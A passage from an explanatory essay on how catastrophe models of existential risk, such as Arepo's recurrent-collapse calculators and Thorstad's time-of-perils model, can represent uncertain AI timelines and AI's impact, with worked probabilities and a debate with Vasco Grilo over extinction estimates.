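# How catastrophe models should represent uncertain AI timelines and impact

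## What catastrophe models calculate and where AI enters

A catastrophe model estimates the probability that civilisation will collapse, go extinct or become lastingly safe. It covers several dangers together, typically nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and advanced artificial intelligence, because a civilisation destroyed by nuclear war in 2060 cannot also be destroyed by a pandemic in 2080. People mostly build these models to set priorities, for instance to find out whether a grant does more good against one danger than against another.

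Catastrophe models take probabilities as inputs, usually yearly ones, and most often produce another probability, such as the chance that humanity ever reaches safety. Some also put a value on the result. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends earlier work by Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski to calculate the value of reducing risk, which also requires assumptions about how the value of the future grows and how long the reduction lasts.

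### A model with three states

The smallest useful model has three states: the time of perils, extinction and security. Civilisation starts in the time of perils, Carl Sagan's phrase for the period in which humanity can destroy its civilisation but is not yet lastingly safe, and can move from there to either of the other two states. For illustration, suppose each year in the time of perils carries a 0.2% chance of extinction, a 0.8% chance of security and a 99% chance of staying in peril for another year.

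This is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the others. What happens next depends only on the present state. Extinction and security are absorbing states, meaning that a civilisation that enters one never leaves. Every path eventually ends in one or the other. Extinction accounts for 0.2 of the 1.0 percentage points of exit probability each year, so the eventual chance of extinction is 20%. After one century, the probabilities are 12.7% for extinction, 50.7% for security and 36.6% for still being in peril.

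Halving the yearly chance of reaching security to 0.4% raises the chance of eventual extinction to one in three, even though no threat has become worse. A model of this kind is as sensitive to how quickly humanity reaches security as to the size of the threats, and AI could plausibly affect both.

The chain has no memory, but a modeller can account for past events by adding states. For example, if recovery should be harder after a second collapse than after a first, the modeller can add separate states, with their own probabilities, for civilisations that have already collapsed once.

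### From a yearly hazard to a century's risk

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a yearly hazard h holds constant for H years, the cumulative hazard is hH, and the chance that the event happens at some point in those years is

1 − e^(−hH).

At 0.2% a year for a century, hH is 0.2 and the probability is about 18%. Adding up a hundred yearly chances would give 20%, which is slightly too much, because the later years threaten only the worlds that survived the earlier ones. (The three-state chain gave 12.7% for the same yearly danger because about half of its worlds reach security within the century and stop running the risk.)

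If the hazard varies over time, its average over the period replaces h. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) give both versions in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* and use the constant one to bound the risk from nature. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, which would be very improbable if the natural extinction rate were high. They conclude that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The 0.2% in the example is 1 in 500, about 28 times the more cautious bound. The fossil record doesn't rule out a figure that high, because the argument covers only risks that our ancestors also faced. People who believe in a time of perils claim that human technology has raised the risk above its natural level, roughly as in this example, and that the risk will fall back.

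Modellers also run the formula backwards, to turn forecasts into yearly inputs. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, did this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters" with a record of success in shorter-range forecasting, debated long-run dangers. The experts' median chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity was 1.22% by 2030 and 8% by 2050. Clancy converts this to about 0.18% a year up to 2030 and 0.35% a year for the two decades after. For the superforecasters he gets 0.04% and 0.06%. Both groups' rates then decline after 2050, which is the shape a time of perils ought to have. Clancy himself calls it weak evidence: most of the changes are much smaller than the spread among the forecasters, and only 14 of them were biosecurity experts.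 (He also uses "time of perils" for biological dangers alone, a narrower sense than the usual one.)

*What is existential security* quotes Toby Ord's definition of security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". A constant hazard of one in 100,000 a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 10 over a million years, which leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of survival. So the yearly risk has to keep falling or stay extremely small. A modeller who treats security as an absorbing state rounds the remaining risk down to zero.

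### State risk and step risk

In the three-state chain, each year of peril carries the same 0.2% risk. This is a state risk, which builds up with time spent in a condition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids: an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk comes from passing through a transition and does not in general increase if the transition takes longer. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, and traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

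*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes how cumulative risk changes over time if AI is treated as a pure step risk. State risks, such as wars and asteroids, accumulate slowly. Cumulative risk then jumps when somebody builds artificial superintelligence and probably stops rising afterward, since either the catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence can prevent all the others. Under these assumptions, delaying superintelligence adds years of state risk but also gives people more years to work on making AI safe.

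*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the danger from AI itself into a state hazard, h(F), which depends on the capability F of existing systems, and a step hazard, k(F) times the rate at which F is rising, which depends on the advance itself. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. Slower development gives the state hazard more time to accumulate, while the total step hazard for the same rise in capability stays the same unless safety research reduces it in the meantime. In the paper's baseline, the two contribute equally to a 75% chance of catastrophe during an unrestrained takeoff. The corresponding cumulative hazard is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is too large to treat as approximately equal to the probability. The 75% follows a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has observed a takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development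 Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, either.

### The problem as Arepo put it

In 2023 a writer who publishes as Arepo proposed a family of Markov chains in which civilisation can collapse and recover many times. He listed their lack of detail about the course of AI as a limitation, but said it was partly deliberate. Far more people had worked on estimating AI's arrival and dangers than on the other catastrophes in his models, so many users would have better estimates than his. People also still disputed whether AI would determine civilisation's future, for good or ill. A model should therefore allow for worlds in which AI is much harder to develop, or much less transformative, than the usual estimates suggest.

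Both reasons seem sound, but a user with a better estimate still needs a way to enter it. "Harder to develop" and "less transformative" are also separate doubts, so they need separate inputs.

One input is the AI timeline, a probability distribution over the date when AI first reaches a given level of capability or impact. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most or all intellectual work, or transformative AI, whose effect on society is comparable to the industrial revolution's. Definitions of both terms vary between sources. The other input is transformativeness, which is how much advanced AI, once built, changes the quantities the model tracks, such as growth rates and the yearly risk of catastrophe.

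A small calculation shows how the two interact. Keep the 0.2% yearly hazard, leave out the route to security, and let AI multiply the hazard from the year it arrives. The chance of extinction within a century is then:

| AI arrives after | Hazard falls to a tenth | Hazard unchanged | Hazard triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.7% | 18.1% | 42.9% |
| 30 years | 7.1% | 18.1% | 38.1% |
| 80 years | 15.1% | 18.1% | 24.4% |

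If AI doesn't change the hazard, its arrival date makes no difference. If it arrives late, its effect on the hazard matters much less than if it arrives early. Late AI and modest AI therefore both bring the century's risk closer to 18%, the figure without AI. A modeller who looks only at the output could mistake one for the other, although the evidence that bears on them is quite different. AI's arrival may also add a one-off risk. If AI arrives after 30 years, has a 10% chance of ending everything at once, and otherwise cuts the remaining hazard to a tenth, the century's risk is 16.4%. That is close to the figure without AI, but the risk arises in a very different way.

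"Harder to develop" also has to mean something narrower in late 2026 than it could in 2023. In 2023, AI that could do hours of skilled software work by itself could still have been a long way off. Systems now do this, so a model should give no weight to a world in which they cannot. It is still uncertain how long AI will take to reach thresholds that no system has met, such as running all of AI research without people or doing every job a person could do remotely. Progress so far does not settle this, and a model has to be able to represent the possibility that it takes decades. A timeline means little unless the modeller says which threshold it refers to. A catastrophe model needs the threshold at which the yearly risks change, and forecasters may well have answered a question about a different one.

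### Four coarse ways to represent AI

A coarse representation describes AI by a few inputs (when it arrives, what happens on arrival, and how it affects other risks) and does not model its technical development. There are at least four such representations. Choosing among them involves structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which states and links a model should contain rather than about its numerical values.

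The simplest approach is to leave AI out, as Arepo did in the first release of the calculators he built from his models and presents in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*. This assumes that AI will not destroy civilisation, secure it, or noticeably change the other dangers during the period in question. That is a very strong assumption for a forecast, but it matters less when comparing two policies, provided AI would scale the results of both by the same factor.

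AI can instead be added as another yearly hazard beside nuclear war and pandemics, which assumes that its danger accumulates year by year and that it affects nothing else in the model. The yearly rates also imply a timeline, even if the modeller didn't intend one. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next century, which is compatible with different timelines. If the hazard is constant, it is about 0.105% a year, and roughly half of the risk falls in the first fifty years. If the hazard doubles every five years, with the same total for the century, the risk over the first fifty years is about 1 in 10,000, and half of the cumulative hazard falls in the last five years.

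Another option is to end the model's run when AI arrives. Clancy does something similar with what he calls epistemic regimes. Past trends are a guide to the future while the present regime lasts, but each year there is a constant chance that transformative AI, nuclear war or some other upheaval ends it, and his baseline model stops counting at that point. The model assumes that today's policy choice makes no difference to how good or bad things are afterward, so later outcomes cancel out when policies are compared, and the annual chance of the regime ending acts as a discount rate. If that chance were 2%, for example, effects fifty years away would count for about 36% of their full value. The method suits Clancy's question, which is whether to speed up science. It suits extinction forecasts much less well, because they have to estimate what happens after AI arrives.

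The last of the four splits the model into states before and after AI, with a yearly chance of moving from one to the other. Arepo proposes this as an improvement to his own calculators. He expects AGI to lead quickly to extinction, to existential security, or to business as usual with a powerful new tool that people can also use as a weapon. The split assumes that AI arrives in a single event with a prompt outcome, and that survivors then face much less danger of extinction from AI but also have almost no chance of AI suddenly making them safe. It can represent both of his doubts. He can set a low yearly chance of the transition if AI is hard to build, and have a large share of transitions end in business as usual if AI changes little.

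Modelling the states after AI requires a second set of probabilities, for a world nobody has seen. Sources also disagree about the prompt outcome. Arepo argues that if a friendly AGI did not bring the danger from unfriendly ones close to zero, then either a more secure AGI would, or an unfriendly one would eventually kill everyone and leave no long-term future to model. That may be right about the very long run, but in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* the danger from a deployed model keeps building up for as long as the model is in use. If that remains true after AGI arrives, extinction could take centuries, and the states after AI need their own yearly AI hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is closer to Arepo's view. It counts hazard only during the takeoff and assumes that the danger then ends, for example because a highly capable AI that is still under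 control can help align its successors.

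## A model of repeated collapse, with and without AI

Arepo's models allow for many collapses, because a civilisation that rebuilds after a nuclear war is back in the time of perils and can have another war. People who study catastrophes short of extinction usually ask whether the survivors would recover, which Arepo thought too narrow a question. For anyone concerned with the very long run, the important question is whether some civilisation in the series eventually reaches lasting safety.

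Each model is a Markov chain whose states are mostly levels of technology. Success means reaching a state he calls interstellar, which he treats as equivalent to existential security.

### From the cyclical model to progress years

The simplest version, the cyclical model, gives every civilisation at a given level of technology the same prospects, however many civilisations came before it. Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, revised it into the form that his simple calculator uses. It has seven states:

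- **Extinction** of whatever kind of life the user values, at any time before the sun dies.
- **Preindustrial**, with technology from before the first industrial revolution.
- **Industrial**, with technology like that of the first industrial revolution but no weapons able to throw civilisation back.
- **Current perils**, the world since 1945.
- **Future perils**, in which a civilisation has had a serious setback and also has technology that could cause another.
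- **Multiplanetary**, with at least two self-sustaining settlements, isolated enough that some catastrophes would spare one of them. A very well-maintained bunker system could qualify.
- **Interstellar**, with self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars, or security gained in some other way.

The original had a single time of perils. Arepo split it because a rebuilt civilisation would differ from ours in fairly predictable ways. It would have to survive its own version of the Cuban missile crisis, and it would have little or no fossil fuel left to industrialise with. But it would also have the ruins of an earlier technology to learn from, and at least one disaster as a warning. He lets the user decide how these factors balance.

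The decay model counts collapses, so prospects can worsen (or improve) with each one. Arepo expects them to worsen, because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. One of his examples is phosphorus, which crops need, and he estimates very roughly that the supply might last between two and fourteen civilisations like ours. If prospects fall steeply, humanity is limited more by the number of attempts than by time, and saving reusable resources may do more good than speeding up recovery. If they fall slowly, small harms that last for many civilisations add up.

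Both versions treat a time of perils as a single state, whereas the perils-focused model divides it into progress years. A progress year is a level of technology, numbered by how many years of uninterrupted progress a civilisation would need to reach it. Arepo put the world at about progress year 71 when 79 calendar years had passed since 1945, to allow for years of weak economic growth. In this model, a pandemic or depression can send civilisation back a few progress years without destroying it.

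He uses a toy calculation to estimate the harm from such a setback. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse during the time of perils is 0.2%. A depression that sets progress back ten years then adds about 2% to the chance of a collapse before humanity settles other planets. If a collapse would cut the chance of eventual success by 20%, the expected loss from the depression is about 0.4% of the long-term value at stake. That is small compared with the loss from extinction, but depressions are much more common.

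Progress years are also a natural unit for an AI timeline. If a modeller ties AI's arrival to a level of technology instead of a calendar date, a setback delays AI along with other technology.

### What the two calculators give

In the simple calculator, the user enters the chance that each state leads next to each of the others. Entering 7% for the transition from current perils to extinction means there is a 7% chance that the present period ends directly in extinction, not a 7% chance each year. The calculator does not model when transitions happen. The user must also enter averages over every visit to a state, which is awkward because the number of visits depends on those same probabilities.

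The full calculator works in yearly steps and needs about 65 parameters, most of which set the shape of a few curves. For the dangers of a time of perils, the yearly probability follows an S-curve,

B / (1 + u^(−A) · e^(−u)), with u = (x − E) / (C · D^k).

Here x is the progress year and k the number of collapses so far. B is the highest yearly risk from the technology, E the progress year in which the risk begins, C the number of years over which the curve extends, and A its steepness. D stretches the curve after each collapse, since a rebuilt civilisation may develop technology more slowly. Arepo then adds a constant background risk.

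Both calculators produce a probability of success from each state. To turn this into a cost, Arepo assumes that success has some enormous fixed value V and that everything else is negligible by comparison. Extinction then costs V times the present chance of success. Falling to a preindustrial state costs V times the drop in that chance. Dividing one by the other removes V and gives the cost of the fall as a share of the cost of extinction:

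| Inputs | Success from the present | Success from a preindustrial state | Cost of falling there, as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator, Arepo's early estimate | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Full calculator, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Full calculator, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Full calculator, Denkenberger's inputs | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

David Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global catastrophes. Arepo's best guess is closer to the pessimistic row, which uses the full calculator's default inputs. In the rows for the full calculator, the preindustrial state is the one after a first collapse. Later preindustrial states are much worse in the pessimistic case, where the probability of success from the time of perils drops from 0.38 today to 0.25 after one collapse, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three.

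The pessimistic inputs include very little direct extinction risk at present. At progress year 71, the S-curve and the background risk together come to about 1 in 45,000 a year, though the curve later climbs towards 1 in 1,850. The yearly chance of falling back to an industrial state is already about 0.2%, roughly a hundred times the extinction risk. In Arepo's test runs, setting the technological extinction risk to zero in every time of perils raised the chance of success from the present only from 0.384 to 0.393. Removing just the risk of falling from the present to an industrial state raised it to 0.500.

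The first release is mainly a model of collapse, and AI alone could change its results. Adding a one-off 10% chance that AI kills everyone before the pessimistic case begins would lower the probability of success from 0.384 to about 0.345. That loss of 0.038 is four times the gain Arepo got from removing technological extinction risk from all times of perils together.

### Why the first release omitted AI

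Arepo thinks nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are likely to threaten civilisation throughout the time of perils. They could also cause repeated collapses in much the same way. A yearly probability suits such dangers, but not AGI if, as he expects, the outcome comes soon after AGI arrives.

Arepo's multiplanetary state also represents AI poorly, because its risk falls with each additional settlement on the reasoning that a disaster on one planet may spare the others. He expects settlements to protect against most threats, with AI as the main exception, since a hostile AI could follow people to other planets. In the pessimistic case, with technological extinction risk in times of perils already set to zero, removing extinction from the multiplanetary state as well raised the probability of success from 0.393 to 0.557.

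He proposes splitting the model into states before and after AGI, which would duplicate this set of states. After AGI, there would be almost no chance of a jump from a time of perils straight to security, because he thinks such a jump only makes sense through a benevolent AGI, and in those worlds AGI has already arrived without bringing security.

The proposal needs few inputs. Let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives before anything else ends the present time of perils. Let *s* be the chance that it then brings security and *b* the chance of business as usual, with extinction taking the rest. Success from the present is then

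a × (s + b × success after AGI) + (1 − a) × success by the other ways out.

AI that is hard to build means a low *a*, and AI that changes little means a high *b*.

Arepo doesn't say how a collapse after AGI should work, but his description lowers the AI risk in *all* later times of perils, including those of civilisations that have collapsed, lost their computers and started again. That is reasonable if surviving AGI once shows that AGI is not very dangerous, but less reasonable if people survived because their particular institutions handled it well. In that case, their descendants would have to build AGI again without those institutions.

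For users who want AI in the calculator before he builds the split, he suggests several workarounds:

- Raise the extinction risk in the middle and late part of the current time of perils only.
- Raise the extinction risk at the start of the multiplanetary state, or alter the code so that this applies only to our own civilisation.
- Run the model with and without extra extinction risk in the later part of every time of perils and the early multiplanetary state, then attribute some share of the difference to AI.

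All of these workarounds treat AI only as a threat. A user who thinks AI might bring security has to change a separate input, the direct route from perils to the interstellar state, which the full calculator sets to zero by default. The workarounds also differ over whether rebuilt civilisations face AI, which has a large effect on the results.

### Four cases worked by hand

The simple calculator is small enough to solve on paper. Arepo published the inputs behind his estimate of 0.52. Write C for the chance of success from current perils, F from future perils, M from the multiplanetary state, I from the industrial state and P from the preindustrial state. His inputs give five equations:

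P = 0.85 I

I = 0.98 F

M = 0.71 + 0.25 F + 0.01 I

F = 0.01 + 0.13 M + 0.42 I + 0.22 P

C = 0.05 + 0.46 M + 0.21 F + 0.14 I + 0.07 P

A number on its own is the chance of going directly to the interstellar state. Extinction contributes nothing, so it does not appear. In the first line, for instance, a preindustrial civilisation has an 85% chance of industrialising and a 15% chance of dying out.

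Substitution gives I, P and M in terms of F: I = 0.98 F, P = 0.833 F and M = 0.71 + 0.2598 F. Putting these into the fourth equation leaves F = 0.1023 + 0.6286 F, so F is 0.1023 / 0.3714, or 0.275. Then I is 0.270, P is 0.229 and M is 0.782, and the last equation gives C as 0.521. Falling to a preindustrial state loses 1 − 0.229/0.521, or 56%, of the value that extinction would lose. These results match Arepo's published output.

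The direct routes from perils to security are the 0.05 in the equation for C and the 0.01 in the equation for F. On Arepo's view that only a benevolent AGI could provide such a route, these two numbers are where AI's success enters the simple calculator. Changing them shows what AI does to the rest of the model. In the table, the first row is Arepo's estimate and the other three are illustrations, in which the remaining exits from the altered state keep their proportions to each other:

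| Case | Success from the present | Success from a preindustrial state | Cost of falling there, as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Illustration: no direct route, now or later | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Illustration: direct route 0.50 in the present only | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Illustration: direct route 0.50 in future perils too | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

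Removing the direct route makes little difference because Arepo gave it so little probability. This row represents both a world in which nobody builds decisive AI and one in which AI arrives but changes little. Humanity still succeeds almost half the time, by settling other planets.

The last two rows use the same optimistic assumption about AI in the present. They differ only in whether a civilisation that has collapsed or had a serious setback can also reach security through AI. If it can, a fall to preindustrial technology is 25% as bad as extinction instead of 69%, because a collapse then mostly delays the chance to reach security through AI rather than ending it.

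If the AI route stays at 0.05 for the present civilisation and rises to 0.50 only for later ones, the chance of success from the present is 0.80, and a collapse is 16% as bad as extinction. Improving AI's prospects now therefore raises that percentage by 9 or 13 points, depending on the future route, while improving them for later civilisations lowers it by 40 or 44 points. For anyone choosing between work on extinction and work on lesser catastrophes, whether a rebuilt civilisation could also build AI can matter more than how likely AI is to succeed now.

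These cases are generous to AI, since raising the probability of the direct route lowers the probability of every other outcome, including extinction. Suppose instead that AI decides the outcome of half of all times of perils and is as likely to kill everyone as to make them safe. If this applies only to the present, the probability of success is 0.51, and a fall to preindustrial technology reduces it by 55% as much as extinction would. If it applies to future perils as well, the probability of success is 0.55 and the figure for the fall is 34%. The effect is weaker but still substantial, because the rebuilt civilisations in Arepo's model otherwise succeed only 28% of the time, so even AI with equal chances of either outcome improves their odds.

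### Could a rebuilt civilisation build AI?

Nobody has good evidence on this, and the considerations that Arepo lists for future times of perils point both ways. A later civilisation might learn from surviving machines and books, but it would probably have to industrialise without cheap coal and oil. With his pessimistic inputs, the technologies of each time of perils take 3.5 times as long to develop as those of the one before. Advanced AI seems especially likely to be delayed, because it needs chip factories and a great deal of electricity, which require a large and rich economy, though the ideas behind it may be easier to preserve than the industry.

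Developing AI more slowly after a collapse isn't necessarily worse, because it gives people longer to think about safety. But it also leaves them exposed to nuclear and biological weapons for longer, which is the effect Arepo worries about. A modeller who copies today's AI timeline into every later civilisation ignores both effects.

A model most needs to account for AI after a collapse if AI is much harder to build than people expect, because a collapse is then more likely to come first. Suppose the yearly chance of falling to an industrial state stays constant at 0.2%, the figure from Arepo's pessimistic case. If decisive AI is eighty years away, the chance of such a collapse beforehand is about 15%. If it is ten years away, the chance is about 2%, and the prospects of rebuilt civilisations hardly affect the total.

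If AI is modest, so that neither ours nor any other civilisation's would bring security or extinction, a later civilisation's ability to build it makes no difference. Recovery then depends on older considerations such as fuel, soil and the chance of settling other planets.

### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo, who commented on drafts of the project and has published many estimates of catastrophic risk, doubts that the part of the model without AI is worth building. He believes the yearly risk of human extinction without transformative AI is astronomically low. His estimates are 5.93 × 10⁻¹² for nuclear war, 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ for supervolcanoes and 2.20 × 10⁻¹⁴ for asteroids and comets. His starting estimates are 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ for wars in general and 4.35 × 10⁻¹⁵ for terrorist attacks.

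Grilo also thinks that if humans went extinct, another intelligent species would probably evolve. The last mass extinction was 66 million years ago. He takes twice that, 132 million years, as the average time for another intelligent species to evolve, and assumes the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years. The chance that none appears is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. If he is right about both claims, a long series of collapses is too improbable to affect any decision, and ordinary measures such as lives saved per dollar would be good enough.

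Grilo describes his method for wars in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*. He took the worst tenth of years by conflict deaths, in which conflicts killed between 0.175% and 0.630% of the world's population, and fitted 111 types of probability distribution to them. He then used the fitted curves to estimate the probability of a year in which everyone dies. Extinction would be about 160 times as deadly as the worst year in the data, so the estimate depends on how the curves behave where there are no observations. Past conflicts also provide little evidence about weapons that nobody has used yet.

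Arepo replied that he distrusts point estimates for events about which people have virtually no information, and that he built the calculators so that people could argue about such inputs. Grilo answered that a range doesn't help much. If the mean of someone's distribution over the yearly risk is 10⁻¹⁰, its 90th percentile cannot be above 10⁻⁹, because a 10% chance of a higher value would be enough to push the mean above 10⁻¹⁰. Arepo preferred geometric means for this kind of uncertainty. Grilo agreed that they are often better for combining different people's forecasts, but said the final figure must be the ordinary mean of the resulting distribution.

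Grilo's arithmetic is right, but his estimate of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² for the yearly risk of nuclear extinction requires near certainty that every model with a much higher answer is wrong. If someone gives even a 1 in 100,000 chance that the yearly risk is one in a million, their mean estimate is already at least 10⁻¹¹, which is higher than his. A fit to historical death tolls cannot justify that much certainty.

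In the stronger part of the reply, Arepo accepts the low figures for direct extinction but argues that a war that doesn't cause extinction can still reduce the chance of success. It might leave people at a preindustrial level for millennia, exposed to natural disasters, or use up resources, so that later civilisations have dangerous biotechnology for centuries before they have the resources to leave the planet. Grilo granted that the calculators can represent this, but he thinks catastrophes on that scale are also very unlikely. He estimated a 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ chance that the climatic effects of a nuclear war kill half of humanity before 2050.

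They also disagreed about how likely another intelligent species is to evolve if humans go extinct. Arepo suspects that the Earth will remain habitable for intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. Under Grilo's formula, this raises the chance that no such species appears from 0.05% to between 2% and 47%. Grilo's high confidence in recovery after extinction therefore depends largely on the assumption that the Earth will remain habitable for a billion years.

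The exchange matters for scenarios in which AI arrives late or has modest effects. If Grilo is right, a world in which AI takes a century to build is fairly safe, since almost nothing else can end civilisation in the meantime. If Arepo's pessimistic inputs are nearer the truth, the same delay carries a serious risk of collapse. A modeller has to judge how large the risk from other causes is before saying what slow AI progress would mean, and estimates of the danger from AI can't answer that question.

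Grilo would not assume that the future loses its value if AI replaces humanity, since the AI systems might have lives that matter. A model with AI has to deal with this possibility, and Arepo's definition of extinction allows for it by referring to whatever kind of life the user values. Two people can therefore expect the same events but assign them to different states of the model, one to extinction and the other to success.

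### What the users' numbers can show

Arepo invited other people to submit inputs for the simple calculator, and five of them did. Solving the same equations with each set gives the following, in order of optimism:

| Inputs from | Direct route to security, now | Direct route, future perils | Success from the present | Cost of falling to preindustrial, as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
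| Vasco Grilo | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Arepo | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| A second Potsdam researcher | 0.39 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Sjir Hoeijmakers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Siao Si Looi | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Hoeijmakers and the Potsdam researchers gave their numbers off the cuff, and six people are too few for a survey. Neither the column's range, from 0.17 to 0.98, nor its average is a guide to humanity's actual prospects.

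The table is more useful for locating disagreements. Hoeijmakers and the second Potsdam researcher have nearly the same chance of success from the present, 0.41 and 0.42. But Hoeijmakers would treat a collapse to preindustrial technology as about a fifth as bad as extinction, while the second Potsdam researcher would treat it as practically as bad. The second Potsdam researcher expects most success to come directly from the present, allows later civilisations no direct route, and gives an industrial civilisation only even odds of reaching another time of perils. Grilo gives the direct route a similar chance now, but he also gives it a large chance later and sees almost no risk at any stage, so on his estimates a collapse barely lowers the chance of success. If the three disagreed about funding, they could focus on what happens after a collapse instead of the overall odds.

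Explicit inputs can also expose unstated assumptions. Someone who donates only to prevent extinction implicitly believes that donating to prevent a lesser catastrophe would not do more good, even counting the catastrophe's effect on humanity's long-run prospects. Arepo hoped the calculators would let people test that belief, as well as David Thorstad's contention that the prospects of a secure future may be too poor to justify the sacrifice.

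The calculators cannot make a guess more reliable by passing it through equations, as Arepo's treatment of AI illustrates. He based his inputs loosely on forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, including one of about 48% that people develop AGI by 2100 and it kills more than 95% of humanity. He marked that figure with an exclamation mark and evidently didn't adopt it, because extinction, collapse and lesser setbacks from *every* cause add up to only 49% of the exits from the present in his inputs. The forecast would have left almost nothing for nuclear war and pandemics. He may well have been right to discount it, but the published numbers don't show how far he did so, or whether he thought AGI was less likely to be developed or less likely to kill that many people if it was.

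A single probability for each exit also hides how unsure the user is. Someone who enters 0.50 for the direct route may think AI has an even chance of success, or may be undecided between a view on which success is nearly certain and one on which it is impossible. To represent that doubt, the user has to run the model several times with different inputs and weight each run by how plausible its inputs are. The simple calculator is fast enough for this, but the full calculator took several minutes or longer per run on Arepo's laptop, which made large numbers of random trials impractical for most users.

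## Models in which AI ends or changes a period of risk

Arepo's calculators estimate whether some civilisation eventually reaches safety. Related models estimate the value of making this century safer, and their results depend mostly on whether the danger will soon end. AI is one of the few developments that might end it quickly, or replace it with a different danger.

### The value of one safer century

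Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

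At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and changes nothing afterwards. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survivors get this century's value, v, plus the expected value of later centuries, v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, so eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth v, the value of one century. The level of risk doesn't affect the result because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but shortens the future that survivors can expect in exact proportion.

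This is a problem for the argument that existential risk deserves enormous effort because it is so high. In this model, reducing the risk by a given proportion is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, and reducing it by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. For example, removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

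Thorstad then lets the value of each century grow. If it grows linearly, a cut of f is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth. At 0.2%, it is worth 50v and 49,950v respectively. If AI speeds up growth but leaves the risk high, the extra growth therefore adds little value, because people probably won't survive to benefit from it.

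A longer-lasting reduction doesn't add much value either. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every century is worth five-ninths of v. Muñoz Morán's model needs an assumption about how long a reduction lasts, which is hard to make once AI is included. A treaty or safety agency might last for centuries in a world like ours but become irrelevant within a year of AI's arrival.

### What a short time of perils changes

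The picture is very different if the danger is temporary. Let the risk stay at r for N centuries and then fall for good to a much lower level, s. A future that begins after the time of perils is worth V = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f · r(1 − r)^(N−1) · V.

The first term is never more than v. The second is the extra chance of getting through the time of perils, multiplied by the value of the safe future on the other side, and it can be very large. With a risk of 20% for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 160v, compared with 0.1v if the danger never ends. (Thorstad's text attaches the 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16 there.)

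The value of the cut depends on both the length of the time of perils and the level of risk afterwards. If the time of perils lasts fifty centuries, the cut is again worth 0.1v, because humanity is very unlikely to survive it. If the later risk is 1% a century, the cut is worth only 1.6v, even when the time of perils lasts just two centuries.

For AI, the second condition matters more. Most estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, or at most by a century or two. If the danger ends after one century instead of two, the cut is worth 200v instead of 160v. Lowering the later risk to 0.01% a century instead of 1% changes that value a hundredfold. A model with century-long steps is too crude for most questions about AI timelines, but its results suggest that users should spend more effort on estimating AI's effects than its arrival date.

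### Wisdom, wealth and space

Thorstad examines three reasons, other than AI, for expecting a short time of perils and finds all three inconclusive.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Thorstad asks how much this could achieve. One of the virtues Ord lists is unity, and a united humanity would consider everyone's interests instead of those of one nation's citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government of one of these countries would consider the interests of at most twenty times as many people as it does now. Thorstad thinks the argument needs an effect orders of magnitude larger.

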